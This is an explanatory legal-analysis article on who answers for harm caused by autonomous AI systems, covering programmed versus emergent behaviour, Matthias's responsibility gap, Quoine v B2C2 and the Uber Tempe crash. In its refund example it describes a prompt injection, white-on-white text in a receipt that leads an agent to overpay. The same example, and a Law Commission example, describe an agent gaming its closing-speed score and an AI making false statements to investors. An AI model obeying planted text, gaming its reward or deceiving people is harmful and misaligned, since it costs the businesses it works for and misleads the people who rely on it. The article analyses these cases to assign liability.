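# Responsibility for autonomous AI actions: telling written instructions from emergent behaviour

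## What "programmed" and "emergent" mean, and why responsibility depends on the difference

Responsibility for autonomous AI actions is the question of who must answer, legally or morally, when an AI system causes harm and no person approved the harmful step. The usual candidates are the organisation that built or trained the system (the developer) and the person or organisation that put it to work (the deployer). Sometimes there is also an outsider who interfered with the system. The system itself is not a candidate at present because it has no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute it, according to *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales.

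Responsibility for an autonomous system's actions depends largely on why the system acted as it did. If a person wrote the harmful behaviour into the system, or told it to behave that way, investigators can look for that person. If the behaviour arose in training, or from several systems acting on one another, there may be no such person, and the defendants can argue that they could not have known it would happen. People often call the first kind of behaviour "programmed" and the second "emergent". Both words are too broad to settle a case, because a single act can have at least five kinds of cause.

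### Rules, training and agents

For much of the twentieth century AI developers wrote their systems' rules by hand, and the same input produced the same output. Most systems now learn instead. Jerrold Soh's *Legal dispositionism and artificially-intelligent attributions* (2023) illustrates the change with a program that estimates whether an offender will reoffend. A programmer might write a formula that adds twice the number of previous convictions, three times the number of violent ones, and the age at first conviction. Or the programmer might give records of past offenders to a learning algorithm. One common kind starts with every weight at zero, predicts that nobody reoffends, measures the error, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The learned weights for the same three factors might be 1.0, 1.5 and −0.1. In these invented figures the weight on age at first conviction has become negative,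 so a later first conviction raises the handwritten score but lowers the learned one. No programmer chose that change, although people did choose the records and what to predict.

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, has billions of such weights. It acquires them by learning to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers or by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for results that score well. The text that the finished model receives is its prompt, which normally includes a system prompt, a standing set of instructions from the developer or deployer.

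An AI agent is a system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands or sending messages, without a person approving each one. In the Law Commission's example, someone tells an agent to plan and book a holiday, and the agent picks the place, finds the hotel and pays. Before acting, many models write out their reasoning, which engineers call a chain of thought. An agent's transcript is the stored record of its inputs, reasoning and actions, and an investigator will usually want it first. The written reasoning is evidence, but it may omit things that drove the action. Asking the model afterwards does not solve this problem, as the Law Commission warns that such answers are not necessarily reliable.

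### One refund, five causes

Suppose a shop hires a customer-service company to handle complaints. The company uses an AI agent built on a large developer's model and lets it pay refunds from the shop's account. The shop owes a customer 100 dollars, but the agent pays 10,000. Nobody is watching, and the customer disappears with the money. The shop wants someone to repay the 9,900 dollars it lost.

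The cause may be a written rule, meaning behaviour that a programmer set down in code so that a given input leads to a known output. If the agent requests a refund of 100 dollars, for example, the payment program might convert this to 10,000 cents, and then a faulty line might request 10,000 dollars from the bank. Anyone with the code can find that line and reproduce the error by running it again. Whoever supplied the payment program is probably responsible, which means the developer if it came with the model and the company if its own staff wrote it.

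The cause may instead be an instruction, which is text that tells a trained system what to do. For example, a manager at the company may have typed 10,000 dollars instead of 100 as the standard refund in the system prompt. Unlike code, an instruction does not determine the outcome, because the model has to interpret it and might follow it in one conversation and flag it as a possible error in the next. But the prompt is on file, probably with a date and a name, and it suggests that the deployer is responsible.

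An outsider can also plant text that an agent may mistake for an order, which engineers call prompt injection. This can happen because the agent reads emails and attachments in the same stream as its instructions. Here the customer sends a receipt with white text on a white background, announcing an approved refund of 10,000 dollars. The fraudster is the obvious person to blame, but also the hardest to find. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a series of case studies of agents working among several people and other agents, found that agents "can be guided" into acts that directly conflict with their owner's interests, including destructive changes to files.

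Learned behaviour results from training on data or rewards, and no line of code states it. Suppose the company trained the model further on 50,000 old conversations in which staff had recorded sums in cents without saying so. The model learns to write 10000 where it should write 100. This is the same error as in the faulty payment program, but an investigator can't find it by reading the code. They have to examine the old conversations, or give the model many similar requests and count the errors. If the error came from the company's data, the company is likely to be held responsible. If the model already made it before the company's training, suspicion shifts to the developer, who also holds the training records.

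Finally, the behaviour may be emergent, meaning learned or collective behaviour that nobody wrote, asked for or specifically planned. The company scores its agent on how quickly complaints close. Payments of 10,000 dollars or more go to a second agent for review, and the handover mistakenly marks the complaint as closed. The first agent keeps notes on what has worked, and after some weeks it is paying 10,000 dollars whenever a customer is slow to agree. The Law Commission describes a closely related problem, "reward hacking", in which a system optimises an outcome in a way its developers did not intend. It is not obvious who is responsible for this refund. The developer never saw the complaints system, the company never wanted large refunds, and there was no fraudster, though somebody may have had good reason to expect this kind of problem.

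These causes can combine. The white-on-white line works only because the model learned in training to act on such text, the company let the agent read attachments, and the payment program had no upper limit. If any one of these were different, the shop would keep its money. A limit equal to the price of the order, placed at the last step before the bank, would have stopped the payment in all five versions. The company that left it out therefore has to explain why, whichever version proves true.

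People sometimes defend a system, or its owner, by saying that the system only followed its programming. In one sense that is true of every computer, since a processor cannot depart from its operations. But a language model's program is mostly a routine for multiplying and adding numbers, and the same routine runs whether the agent pays 100 dollars or 10,000. The difference in payment comes from the weights and the text. Knowing that the system followed its programming therefore helps an investigator understand the faulty payment line, but is almost no help with the other four versions.

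### The legal ideas

The shop would look first to its contract with the company. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of judges, barristers and academics, issued a non-binding statement on harm caused by AI under English private law. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) quotes the Taskforce's view that AI as the subject of a contract "poses no special difficulty". According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a court will probably treat an agent as its deployer's instrument and hold the deployer to what the agent agrees with customers.

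Where there is no contract, most claims rest on negligence. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, broke it by acting carelessly, and so caused reasonably foreseeable harm, meaning harm of a kind that a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have expected. The Law Commission imagines a household robot that injures an infant while cleaning, after an enormous number of tests without any such accident. Nobody can tell whether the robot mistook the child for rubbish or calculated that the home would stay cleaner with the child out of the way. The injury could still be foreseeable, because a reasonable maker could expect that a machine moving around an infant might hurt the infant, and the exact mechanism need not be foreseeable. But if the maker took all reasonable precautions, it did not break its duty of care and so was not negligent.

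How broadly the harm is described therefore matters. It is easy to foresee that an agent will pay the wrong amount, but hard to foresee that it will discover that payments above a threshold close complaints. Cecil Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, expects claimants in US courts to describe the harm broadly and defendants to describe it narrowly, and wants courts to recognise broad categories of foreseeable harm when they decide whether a duty exists. The proposal covers only personal injury, so it would not help the shop, whose loss is financial. The UK taskforce takes a similar view for England. In a passage quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the taskforce considers a developer or deployer highly likely to be liable for harm from autonomous acts, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". If a bad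 actor misuses the AI, it considers them unlikely to be liable unless the AI was obviously dangerous, or they could and should have prevented the misuse but did not. The shop's lawyers would press that last exception, because prompt injection is a well-known trick.

Most crimes, and some civil claims, also require a mental element such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. An AI's "knowledge" does not count. The Law Commission gives the example of a company that leaves all its messages to investors to an AI system, which learns that false statements bring in more money. English law makes it an offence to mislead investors in this way knowingly or recklessly. But no employee read the messages, so the company can hardly be said to have known that any particular statement was false, and it was reckless only if it was aware of the risk and took it unreasonably. An investor could therefore be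 deceived without any offence being committed. In the refund example, only the fraudster clearly has a guilty mind.

Strict liability does not require proof of fault. Its main form here is liability for defective products, under which an injured person must prove the defect and the harm but not carelessness. European countries adopted such rules from the 1980s, partly because producers had become remote from the users of their goods. An importer or supplier may have to pay if the claimant cannot feasibly sue the producer. Under such a rule, whether an AI system counts as a product matters more than whether the defect is in a line of code or in a weight. Abungu thinks courts are increasingly open to accepting that AI systems are products.

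Vicarious liability makes one person answer for another's wrong, as an employer does for an employee's. The UK taskforce concludes that English law does not extend this to AI agents. As Mishcon de Reya explains, a party is vicariously liable only for a legal person who is itself liable, and an AI is not a legal person. But the taskforce also says that some duties cannot be passed on, such as a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely. Whoever owes such a duty is likely to be liable for harm that an AI causes in breach of it, even if the decision to use the AI was not negligent. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) sets out the policy case for treating an agent like an employee. A company could then no more escape liability by pointing to its agent's autonomy than by pointing to a clerk's, and would have one less incentive to replace the clerk.

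### Matthias's responsibility gap

These doctrines leave some harms uncovered, and one argument holds that for learning machines the failure goes much deeper. In 2004 Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, treated moral and legal responsibility together and reasoned roughly as follows:

1. It is just to hold a person responsible for an action only if that person had control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely among alternatives.
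2. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual states what the machine will do, and so passes control to the operator. The operator answers for the results while the machine works as specified. The manufacturer answers when it does not.
3. A learning machine goes on changing its own rules after release, in response to whatever it meets.
4. So neither manufacturer nor operator can predict a particular action of the machine, or avert it.
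5. So neither has the control that step 1 demands, and it is unjust to hold either of them responsible.

One of Matthias's examples is a vehicle on Mars that stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, with an estimate of how hard each stretch was to cross, and steers by comparing new ground with old. It falls into a hole, though no command from the operator sent it there. The programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the decision rested partly on pictures the vehicle took after landing. Another of his examples is an office lift that learns the traffic in its building and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, at great cost. Matthias argues that a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so its creator must permit them in advance. He adds that an agent acts where its creator can't see it, so the creator may learn of a fault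 too late to step in.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies the argument to present-day agents, on the grounds that no user, developer, deployer or third party has complete control of them. But the law usually requires less than complete control. The keeper of an animal can be liable when it bites, as Soh notes, and a landlord can be liable for a tenant's nuisance.

Step 3 doesn't describe most current agents well. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after release until someone trains it again. During use, the text around the model changes, including prompts, web pages and the agent's own notes. The agent's actions are still hard to predict, because the model has so many weights, its inputs keep changing, and it usually picks its words with some randomness. So step 4 can hold even when step 3 doesn't. But investigators can often give the same model the same text again and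 watch what it does, which puts them in a better position than Matthias supposed.

The move from step 4 to step 5 is weaker. Even if nobody could predict this refund, somebody may still have had control over the risk of wrong refunds. Matthias dismisses statistical prediction because knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best performance does not rule out an error. That is true, but a company that knows three refunds in a hundred will be wrong can set a limit, buy insurance or have a person check the large ones, and negligence law covers those decisions. Matthias partly concedes the point in a footnote, which says that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such a lift without adequate warning, though there may have been no safe alternative to sell. That may be true of Mars vehicles and cancer diagnosis, but there plainly was a safe alternative for refunds.

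Zoë Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, makes the moral version of this reply. Porter grants that control and knowledge may be missing when the harm occurs, and traces responsibility back to the decision to delegate the task, which the user, the designers and those who approved the system all helped to make. They deserve blame if they were negligent or if the system's purpose did not justify the risk it imposed on others. Abungu traces responsibility further back, arguing that developers chose the unpredictability by preferring performance to designs that people can understand. This is persuasive where a simpler design would have been adequate. For language models, the relevant choice is the decision to release them, because nobody yet knows how to build a fully understandable one of equal ability.

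Some of the gap still remains, because a developer and deployer who took every reasonable precaution have broken no duty, and crimes that require knowledge may have no culprit. Proof is a separate difficulty. According to the Law Gazette, the UK statement's drafters themselves said that "liability gaps" may emerge over proving causation when autonomous systems make decisions. The Law Commission observes that people, too, cause harm for which nobody is liable, and that what matters is whether a given gap is acceptable. Matthias would have to agree in part, since Matthias accepts that society bears the cost when a remote-controlled vehicle is lost in a Martian sandstorm through no one's fault.

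### Looking to those who shaped the system

Soh disputes the assumption behind the argument, that an AI system acts of its own accord. Psychologists have found that people tend to explain conduct by the actor's character and overlook the circumstances. Soh calls the legal form of this habit dispositionism, and illustrates it with *Miller v Jackson*, a 1977 English case about cricket balls landing on a family's property. One judge in the majority described the balls as "falling like thunderbolts from the heavens". A cricket ball has no intentions, so the sensible question is who hit it. Soh thinks that courts and commentators make the same mistake in earnest when they write that an AI "drove" or "invented". An AI system is better seen as a "situational character", whose behaviour comes from its training data, its design and the setting in which it runs. This is true even if the AI is opaque,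 since a legal system is also opaque to most people and nobody concludes that it acts of its own accord.

Soh proposes finding out what the system technically is and expecting anyone who pleads its autonomy to prove it. The next step is to list everyone who shaped the behaviour and, where the liability is divisible, share it according to their contributions. This works well for the emergent refund, where nobody was obviously responsible. The developer trained the model, but the company that deployed it chose the score, connected the two agents and set no limit, so the company has the largest share. California has since gone further and barred defendants from pleading the AI's autonomy at all.

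Part of Soh's argument is now out of date. Soh wrote that the systems of 2022 could not act beyond what they were programmed to do, and gave the example of a chatbot that could announce a wish for a family but take no steps towards one. Agents now take many kinds of steps, including some that nobody foresaw. A later summary by Soh, in *Attributing Legal Consequences to and from AI Systems*, applies the argument to large language models and relies mainly on the sounder claim that people determine the data, code and setting that determine what the system does. But people are not at fault merely for shaping a system, since a negligence claim still requires a careless act. Soh accepts that the approach may lead towards schemes that compensate victims without any finding of fault.

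*Operational Agency* (2026) takes a position between the two camps. It accepts that an AI system can generate risk independently, but describes that independence as a veil over human choices. Laypeople seem to recognise those choices without much prompting. In the experiments of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants who gave an AI the leading causal role still held its developer causally responsible. Adding the developer to the scenario lowered their ratings of the human user and left those of the AI largely unchanged. These intuitions do not settle what is just, but they count against the idea that a machine's autonomy leads people to overlook the humans behind it.

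Daria Kim's *What Is Emerging in Artificial Intelligence Systems?* (Max Planck Law, 2024) separates two meanings of "emergent". In the strong sense, a whole has new causal powers that its parts lack. In the weak sense, the parts together produce something that none of them has alone, as thousands of bricks make a shelter. Kim argues that neural networks are emergent only in the weak sense, because arithmetic on numbers fully determines their output. She also argues that talk of a system with "a mind of its own" distracts lawyers from human causes that have become dispersed and distant. Others, whom Kim cites, doubt that the abilities called emergent belong to the models, and attribute them to the metrics researchers use.

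Kim is right about causes, but an explanation that exists in principle may not help a claimant. A complete arithmetical account of the 10,000-dollar refund would run to billions of steps and never mention refunds. The shop would do better to ask the company why the agent scored higher for closing complaints quickly.

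## Quoine v B2C2: a trading program that followed fixed rules

A written rule is the easiest kind of cause to trace, and a dispute between two cryptocurrency businesses in Singapore shows how judges deal with one. Late on 19 April 2017, a program belonging to B2C2, an English trading company, sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin on an exchange run by Quoine, at roughly 250 times the going rate. At the dollar values B2C2's own software used, the program had exchanged about $15,000 of ether for $3.7 million of bitcoin. Nobody at either company or among the buyers knew of the sales until they were complete. Quoine cancelled them the next day, and B2C2 sued. The facts come mainly from the trial judgment, the Singapore International Commercial Court's *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), and the law from the appeal, the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

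### From a password change to a price of 10 bitcoin

Quoine ran the exchange and also traded on it as a market maker, a trader that constantly offers to buy and to sell and earns the difference between the two prices. Its Quoter program copied prices from other exchanges and placed orders based on them. Quoine's chief technology officer estimated that the company did about 98 per cent of the market making on its exchange. On 13 April staff changed some passwords for security reasons and forgot to update the Quoter to match. The Quoter could no longer fetch outside prices, so it stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin. An alert should have warned the staff, but it was switched off.

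Trading was slow, so the old orders lasted for most of a week. The exchange's software kept simulating what each customer who traded with borrowed funds would gain or lose by closing their position at the prices then on offer. Because very few orders were left by 19 April, the simulation showed that two of these customers might be unable to repay the ether they had borrowed from Quoine. The software began buying ether on behalf of one of them, a firm called Pulsar, at 11.31 pm, and on behalf of the other, Yu Tomita, at 11.53 pm.

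The exchange's software bought the cheapest ether on offer, with no upper limit. According to the Singapore International Commercial Court, it started at 0.03949 bitcoin per ether and worked up to 0.04233, where Quoine's own old orders ran out. It then paid between 0.05 and 1 bitcoin to other traders, including Pulsar itself. At 11:52 B2C2's program offered ether at 9.99999 and 10 bitcoin, and the software bought that too because there was nothing cheaper. Pulsar had about 13.5 bitcoin in its account, but the exchange charged it more than 3,000 because nobody had programmed a check on whether a customer could pay. The trial judge counted seven trades with B2C2 and the appeal judges counted 13, but they agreed on the totals.

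Maxime Boonen, a co-founder of B2C2 who wrote nearly all of its trading software, set the price of 10 bitcoin in a line of code. Normally the program read the 20 best orders on each side of the market, ignored very small ones and calculated its own price from the rest. It would have stopped if the order book was empty. Boonen wanted it to run day and night without supervision, so he made it always add fallback prices to its internal copy of the order book. The fallback price for selling ether was at first close to infinity and later came to about 50 bitcoin. In June 2016 he lowered it to 10, partly so that exchanges would not reject the order. He told the court that he wanted a price at which B2C2 "would not regret it" if somebody accepted.

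Quoine suspected that the program had been set up as a trap. Its expert witness noted that the program had a minimum order size but no maximum. Boonen replied that the code did in effect limit how much ether it could sell, though not how much bitcoin it could receive in return. The expert was also suspicious of a change Boonen had made to the code on 13 April, the day of the password error. B2C2 held most of the evidence on this, including the confidential code, and the expert never saw the changes made that day. But Boonen had chosen every number in the program, and Quoine's lawyers could question him about them. The trial judge, Simon Thorley, accepted that the change on 13 April was a routine adjustment and that Boonen had capped ether because he thought it the riskier currency. He found the programming "opportunistic" but "in no respect sinister".

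### Whose knowledge counts when two programs make a contract

Under Quoine's terms, a filled order was "irreversible". Some other exchanges had a clause that let them undo abnormal trades, but Quoine did not add one until September 2017. It relied mainly on the law of unilateral mistake, which can release a party who contracted by mistake if the other side knew. In Singapore, there is no contract if the other side actually knew of a mistake about a fundamental term, or shut its eyes to an obvious one. If the other side only ought to have known but also behaved unconscionably, a court can set the contract aside. These rules assume that somebody on each side was thinking about the bargain when it was made, but nobody was thinking about these trades when they were made.

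Quoine asked the court to imagine the buyers and B2C2 meeting on a trading floor that night. Thorley thought this was artificial, since both sides had chosen to trade without meeting. He looked instead for the person whose decisions explained what the machine did. He reasoned that for a kitchen blender this is the cook, who puts in the ingredients and starts it, while for a trading program it is the programmer, who made the relevant decisions long before the trade.

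The Singapore Court of Appeal agreed by four judges to one, but extended the period during which knowledge of a mistake counts. That period runs from the writing of the program until the contract is made, and the court considers what the person running the program knew as well as what the programmer knew. Otherwise a trader could discover that customers were buying by mistake, leave the program running and keep the profit. Two academics, Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik, had objected that no programmer can know about a mistake that has not happened yet. The majority replied that the programmer need not foresee the particular mistake, as long as he knew, or ought to have known, that the offer "would only ever be accepted by a party operating under a mistake", and wrote the program to take advantage of this.

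Boonen passed that test. He knew that the order book might empty and that his program would then offer ether at 10 bitcoin, but he thought a sale at that price unlikely and had not considered in detail how one might happen. He had not thought about customers who traded with borrowed funds. The majority said that he would have had to foresee "a perfect storm". There was also no sign that he had noticed the order book shrinking before the trades.

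The majority also had a more basic objection, which was that the buyers were mistaken about whether the exchange would work, not about the terms of the contracts. The judges compared Quoine's failure to a false statement by an outsider, which does not undo a bargain with a seller who had no part in it. This objection could have settled the main claim of mistake without any discussion of programmers. The judges went on to consider Boonen's knowledge by assuming that the mistake was of the right kind. A later court that dislikes the programmer rule may therefore be able to avoid it.

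Quoine was therefore liable to B2C2 for breaching their contract by reversing the trades, although B2C2 lost a separate claim that Quoine had held the bitcoin on trust. The court left the amount of damages for a later hearing. Thorley listed seven omissions that had deprived Quoine of a chance to avoid liability, including the missing clause, the silent alert and the absence of any price range for forced purchases. Pulsar might have had its own claim against Quoine, but Thorley did not decide that.

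### The dissent

Jonathan Mance, the fifth appeal judge, agreed that the case did not fit the stricter form of unilateral mistake. He would have used the court's more flexible power to set contracts aside, and would instead have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought, knowing what was happening in the market that night. In his view, such a trader could only have concluded that something had gone badly wrong. He called computers "outworkers, not overlords" and saw no reason why using them should bind people to a result that anyone would recognise as an error.

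At 6.15 the next morning, Boonen emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". The judges in the Singapore Court of Appeal disagreed about what this email showed. The majority took it as a sign that he had planned nothing, and in any case it came too late to count as knowledge at the time of the contract. Mance took it as proof that B2C2 recognised the mistake as soon as a person looked. Boonen testified that he first considered an error in Quoine's system or his own, found no apparent error in either, and then thought that something incredible must have happened in the market overnight. Mance doubted that this last thought could have lasted more than a second, since B2C2 was connected to 15 exchanges.

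On the price itself, Mance's argument is more convincing. Nobody suggested that anyone would knowingly have paid 10 bitcoin for an ether that night. The majority's test is also very hard for a mistaken buyer to meet, because the buyer fails if the programmer had in mind even one innocent way the price might be reached. Boonen had one in mind, and described another currency pair whose real market price had moved past the expected range, so that the fallback price acted as a safety limit.

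Mance is less convincing about how easily the trades could be undone. He relied on the absence of harm to B2C2 or anyone else, but recorded that B2C2's software had sold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine stepped in. Neither side had argued that these sales prevented the trades from being reversed, so he left them aside. In another case such sales might matter a great deal, because a program can commit its owner to new trades within seconds of a mistaken one. The majority's rule at least lets traders rely on what their screens show. It also leaves Quoine and its customers to sort out the loss, and Quoine was the one party that could easily have prevented it. Mance answered that the cause might just as well have been a mouse chewing through the cable. That is fair, but a price limit on forced purchases would have protected Quoine in that case too.

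### Why the rule stops at deterministic programs

The judges stated their rule for deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. The Singapore International Commercial Court called B2C2's software "largely deterministic" and compared such programs to robots on a car assembly line. Thorley expected the law to develop further, especially for a computer that "could therefore be said to have a mind of its own". He declined to develop it himself because a trial judge should go no further than the facts require. He quoted a British judge, Lord Briggs, who was confident that courts would learn to identify the governing mind of a robot when they had to.

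The Singapore Court of Appeal connected the program to Boonen on the basis that the program was deterministic. If a program can do only what its programmer wrote, a judge can trace the price back to the person who chose it. The majority gave no equivalent method for software that develops its own responses, and suggested that Parliament might eventually want to redesign the law on algorithmic trading.

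But a program can be deterministic even if nobody wrote its prices into it. A trained model with fixed weights and its random choices switched off also gives the same output each time for the same input. The court treated repeatability and human authorship as if they came together, as they did in Boonen's code. The programmer's state of mind is informative because he wrote the rules, not because the program is repeatable. An investigator can more easily reproduce a strange price if the model is repeatable, but that does not show that anybody intended the price.

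### The UN model law and the British statement

Another approach attributes the act without looking for its author. In July 2024 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which UNCITRAL (2025) has published with a guide for legislators. A model law is a template and has no force until a country enacts it. This one covers systems that operate "in a deterministic or non-deterministic manner". Under article 7, the parties may agree on how to attribute automated acts between themselves. If they have not, an act is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and this does not change merely because the act was unexpected. Article 10 adds that, unless the law provides otherwise, using an automated system does not by itself excuse anyone from the consequences of breaking a legal rule.

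Even when an automated act is attributed to a party, the other party cannot always enforce the result. Under Article 8, which countries may leave out, the other party cannot benefit from the act if the party whose system acted could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that it was not expected.

Suppose this had been the law in Singapore and the forced purchases counted as Pulsar's acts. Pulsar said that it had never contemplated trades so far from the market price, and Thorley could well understand why, although Quoine's published warnings did mention very unfavourable prices. The second condition is harder to apply. B2C2 plainly knew by 6.15 am, when Boonen sent his email, but article 8 does not specify when the knowledge must exist. If the relevant time is when B2C2 tries to keep the bitcoin, the outcome is close to Mance's. If it is when the programs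 made the contract, a judge again has to decide whose knowledge to examine, and may again choose Boonen's.

Companies can avoid some of this uncertainty by agreeing on terms in advance, as Quoine could have done. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft set of standard clauses for that purpose, though the European Law Institute had not approved the May 2026 version.

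The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce has considered the systems that the Singapore judges did not address. According to CMS's *UKJT consultation*, its draft statement defined AI as "a technology that is autonomous", meaning that the relationship between input and output is unpredictable, the reasoning is opaque and the user has limited control over the output. Boonen's program hardly fits this definition, since he could explain the price and the conditions that triggered it. Mishcon de Reya describes the taskforce's position as largely unchanged in the final version. The taskforce expects the existing rules of contract and tort to govern most cases and to be flexible enough for new ones.

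Part of the difficulty in the Singapore case will return under those rules. 5RB's *Liability for AI harms legal statement published* lists deceit among the subjects covered, and deceit depends on the defendant's state of mind. A judge would have to find a person whose knowledge counts, as with the AI-written messages to investors that no employee read. The taskforce's statement is not binding, but it may carry weight. In Quoine v B2C2, the Singapore Court of Appeal discussed an earlier taskforce statement on whether cryptocurrency is property. The Ministry of Justice supports the taskforce, and Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of England's most senior judges, chairs it, according to Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026).

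### If the program had learned the price

In a hypothetical version of the case, Boonen writes no fallback price. Instead, B2C2 trains a model on several years of trades and rewards it for profit, much as some sellers already use software that learns what to charge. The model learns to offer ether at 10 bitcoin each whenever the order book is empty. Quoine makes the same password error, and the same trades follow.

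The contracts would probably still exist, because both sides still chose to let software trade for them. But the Singapore Court of Appeal described the parties as content with what their programs did, at least within "their programmed parameters". Boonen's price was one of those parameters. A model with no upper limit on its prices has no obvious parameter of this kind, so B2C2's opponents could argue that nobody had agreed to be bound by whatever price it produced.

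The majority asked why the programmer had made the program produce a particular output. With a trained program, there would be no such decision to explain. Boonen could testify about the training data and reward he chose, but his reasons for choosing them would reveal little about a price he had never seen. Quoine could hardly prove he actually knew that only a mistaken buyer would accept that price. The less a company knew about its own software, the safer it would be from this argument, which is a poor incentive. Prosecutors would face a similar obstacle with computer crimes that require intent.

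What Boonen ought to have known would matter more. A careful developer might be expected to test a trading model on an empty order book, and one such test could have revealed the price. Quoine would still have to show unconscionable conduct, because carelessness alone is not enough. It might have a stronger argument about the period after training, which the majority's rule also covers. Mance mentioned that B2C2's real program regularly sent orders at its fallback prices, which other traders ignored. If the learning model had done the same, B2C2's logs would contain the offers, and anyone who had read them and left the model running would have to explain that decision.

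If the model had learned the price, one of Quoine's failed defences might become arguable again. Quoine had argued that both sides shared a mistake, since each assumed that it was trading near the market price. The majority rejected this because Boonen had deliberately written a price of 10, so B2C2 could not have made that assumption. With a learned price, B2C2 might well have assumed that its offers stayed close to the market. Quoine would still have to overcome the objection that the mistake was about the exchange, not the terms.

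The investigator would also need different evidence: the training data, the reward and a copy of the model as it was on 19 April. The copy would matter most if the model kept learning after that date. The investigator could test it on order books with fewer and fewer orders and record the price it set each time. B2C2 would hold this evidence, as it held the code in the real case, but no witness could explain the purpose of the number 10.

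Mance's test would work almost the same way after the change, because it depends on what a reasonable trader would think of the trade, not on how the seller's program arrived at the price. The test works well when the price is 250 times too high, but if a model had learned to ask five per cent too much, a trader looking at the screen the next morning would probably have noticed nothing wrong.

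## Two fatal car crashes: Uber in Tempe and Tesla in Key Largo

B2C2's trading program contained only written rules, and the man who wrote them could explain each number in court. Driving software usually combines written rules with learned behaviour, for example in recognising pedestrians and bicycles. On 18 March 2018 a test car with such software killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo SUV, with its own experimental driving system, and an employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. Arizona prosecutors charged Vasquez but not Uber. In April 2019 a Tesla with its Autopilot driver assistance switched on ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22. A federal jury in Florida ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million.

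### The last 5.6 seconds in Tempe

The fullest account of the first crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates accidents. Uber gave the NTSB the data from the trip, and NTSB investigators worked out what the driving system had registered at each moment.

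The system detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", then predicted its path from the label and its earlier positions. The label mattered because, for example, a vehicle in a lane normally follows the lane. The system assumed no goal for an object labelled "other", so it treated the object as standing still. Whenever an object's label changed, the system disregarded the positions recorded before the change.

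At 9.58 pm the SUV was in the right-hand lane, travelling at about the 45 mph speed limit. The road was dry and had street lighting. Herzberg was walking from the median on the left towards the SUV's lane, at a place without a crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Standing still |
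| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the left lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the SUV's lane; system plans to steer around it |
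| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane; too late to steer around it; one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Delay ends; alert sounds; system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Vasquez takes the steering wheel |

The system recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about three-quarters of the SUV's maximum on that road, or for braking that built up faster than a set limit. In an emergency, the software first held off braking for one second to check for a false alarm or let the human take over. It would then brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this could still prevent the collision. Braking could no longer do so, so the system sounded an alert and planned to slow down gently. Vasquez looked down about six seconds before the impact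 and looked up about one second before it. She braked 0.7 seconds after the SUV hit Herzberg.

### The learned labels and the written rules

Uber almost certainly trained the classifier that produced these labels on examples, rather than writing rules for it. The NTSB describes the development of such systems as reliant on machine learning, and nobody would write a rule that classifies a woman pushing a bicycle as a car, an unknown object, a car again and then a bicycle.

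Uber's staff wrote the rest, deciding that a change of label should erase an object's history, that the software should wait a second before emergency braking, and that it should not brake hard merely to soften a collision it could not prevent. They also arranged for Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber did not want false alarms from an experimental system to cause extreme manoeuvres. It switched off Volvo's braking because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way of prioritising commands from both. Each choice was a human decision about a known problem, and an investigator could ask who made it and why.

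It is less clear why the system never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian. In one passage the NTSB says this was because she was crossing away from a crosswalk, and Uber had not designed the system to allow for jaywalkers. In another it says that identifying objects is hard for any automated driving system. The first explanation points towards a decision at Uber, and the second towards the limits of what the classifier had learned. Choosing between them would require examining the classifier and its training data, which Uber held. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists a chief of staff from Uber's self-driving division and a Volvo director as members of the investigating group. The investigators also depended on Uber for a playback of the sensor data, an arrangement that worked because Uber cooperated.

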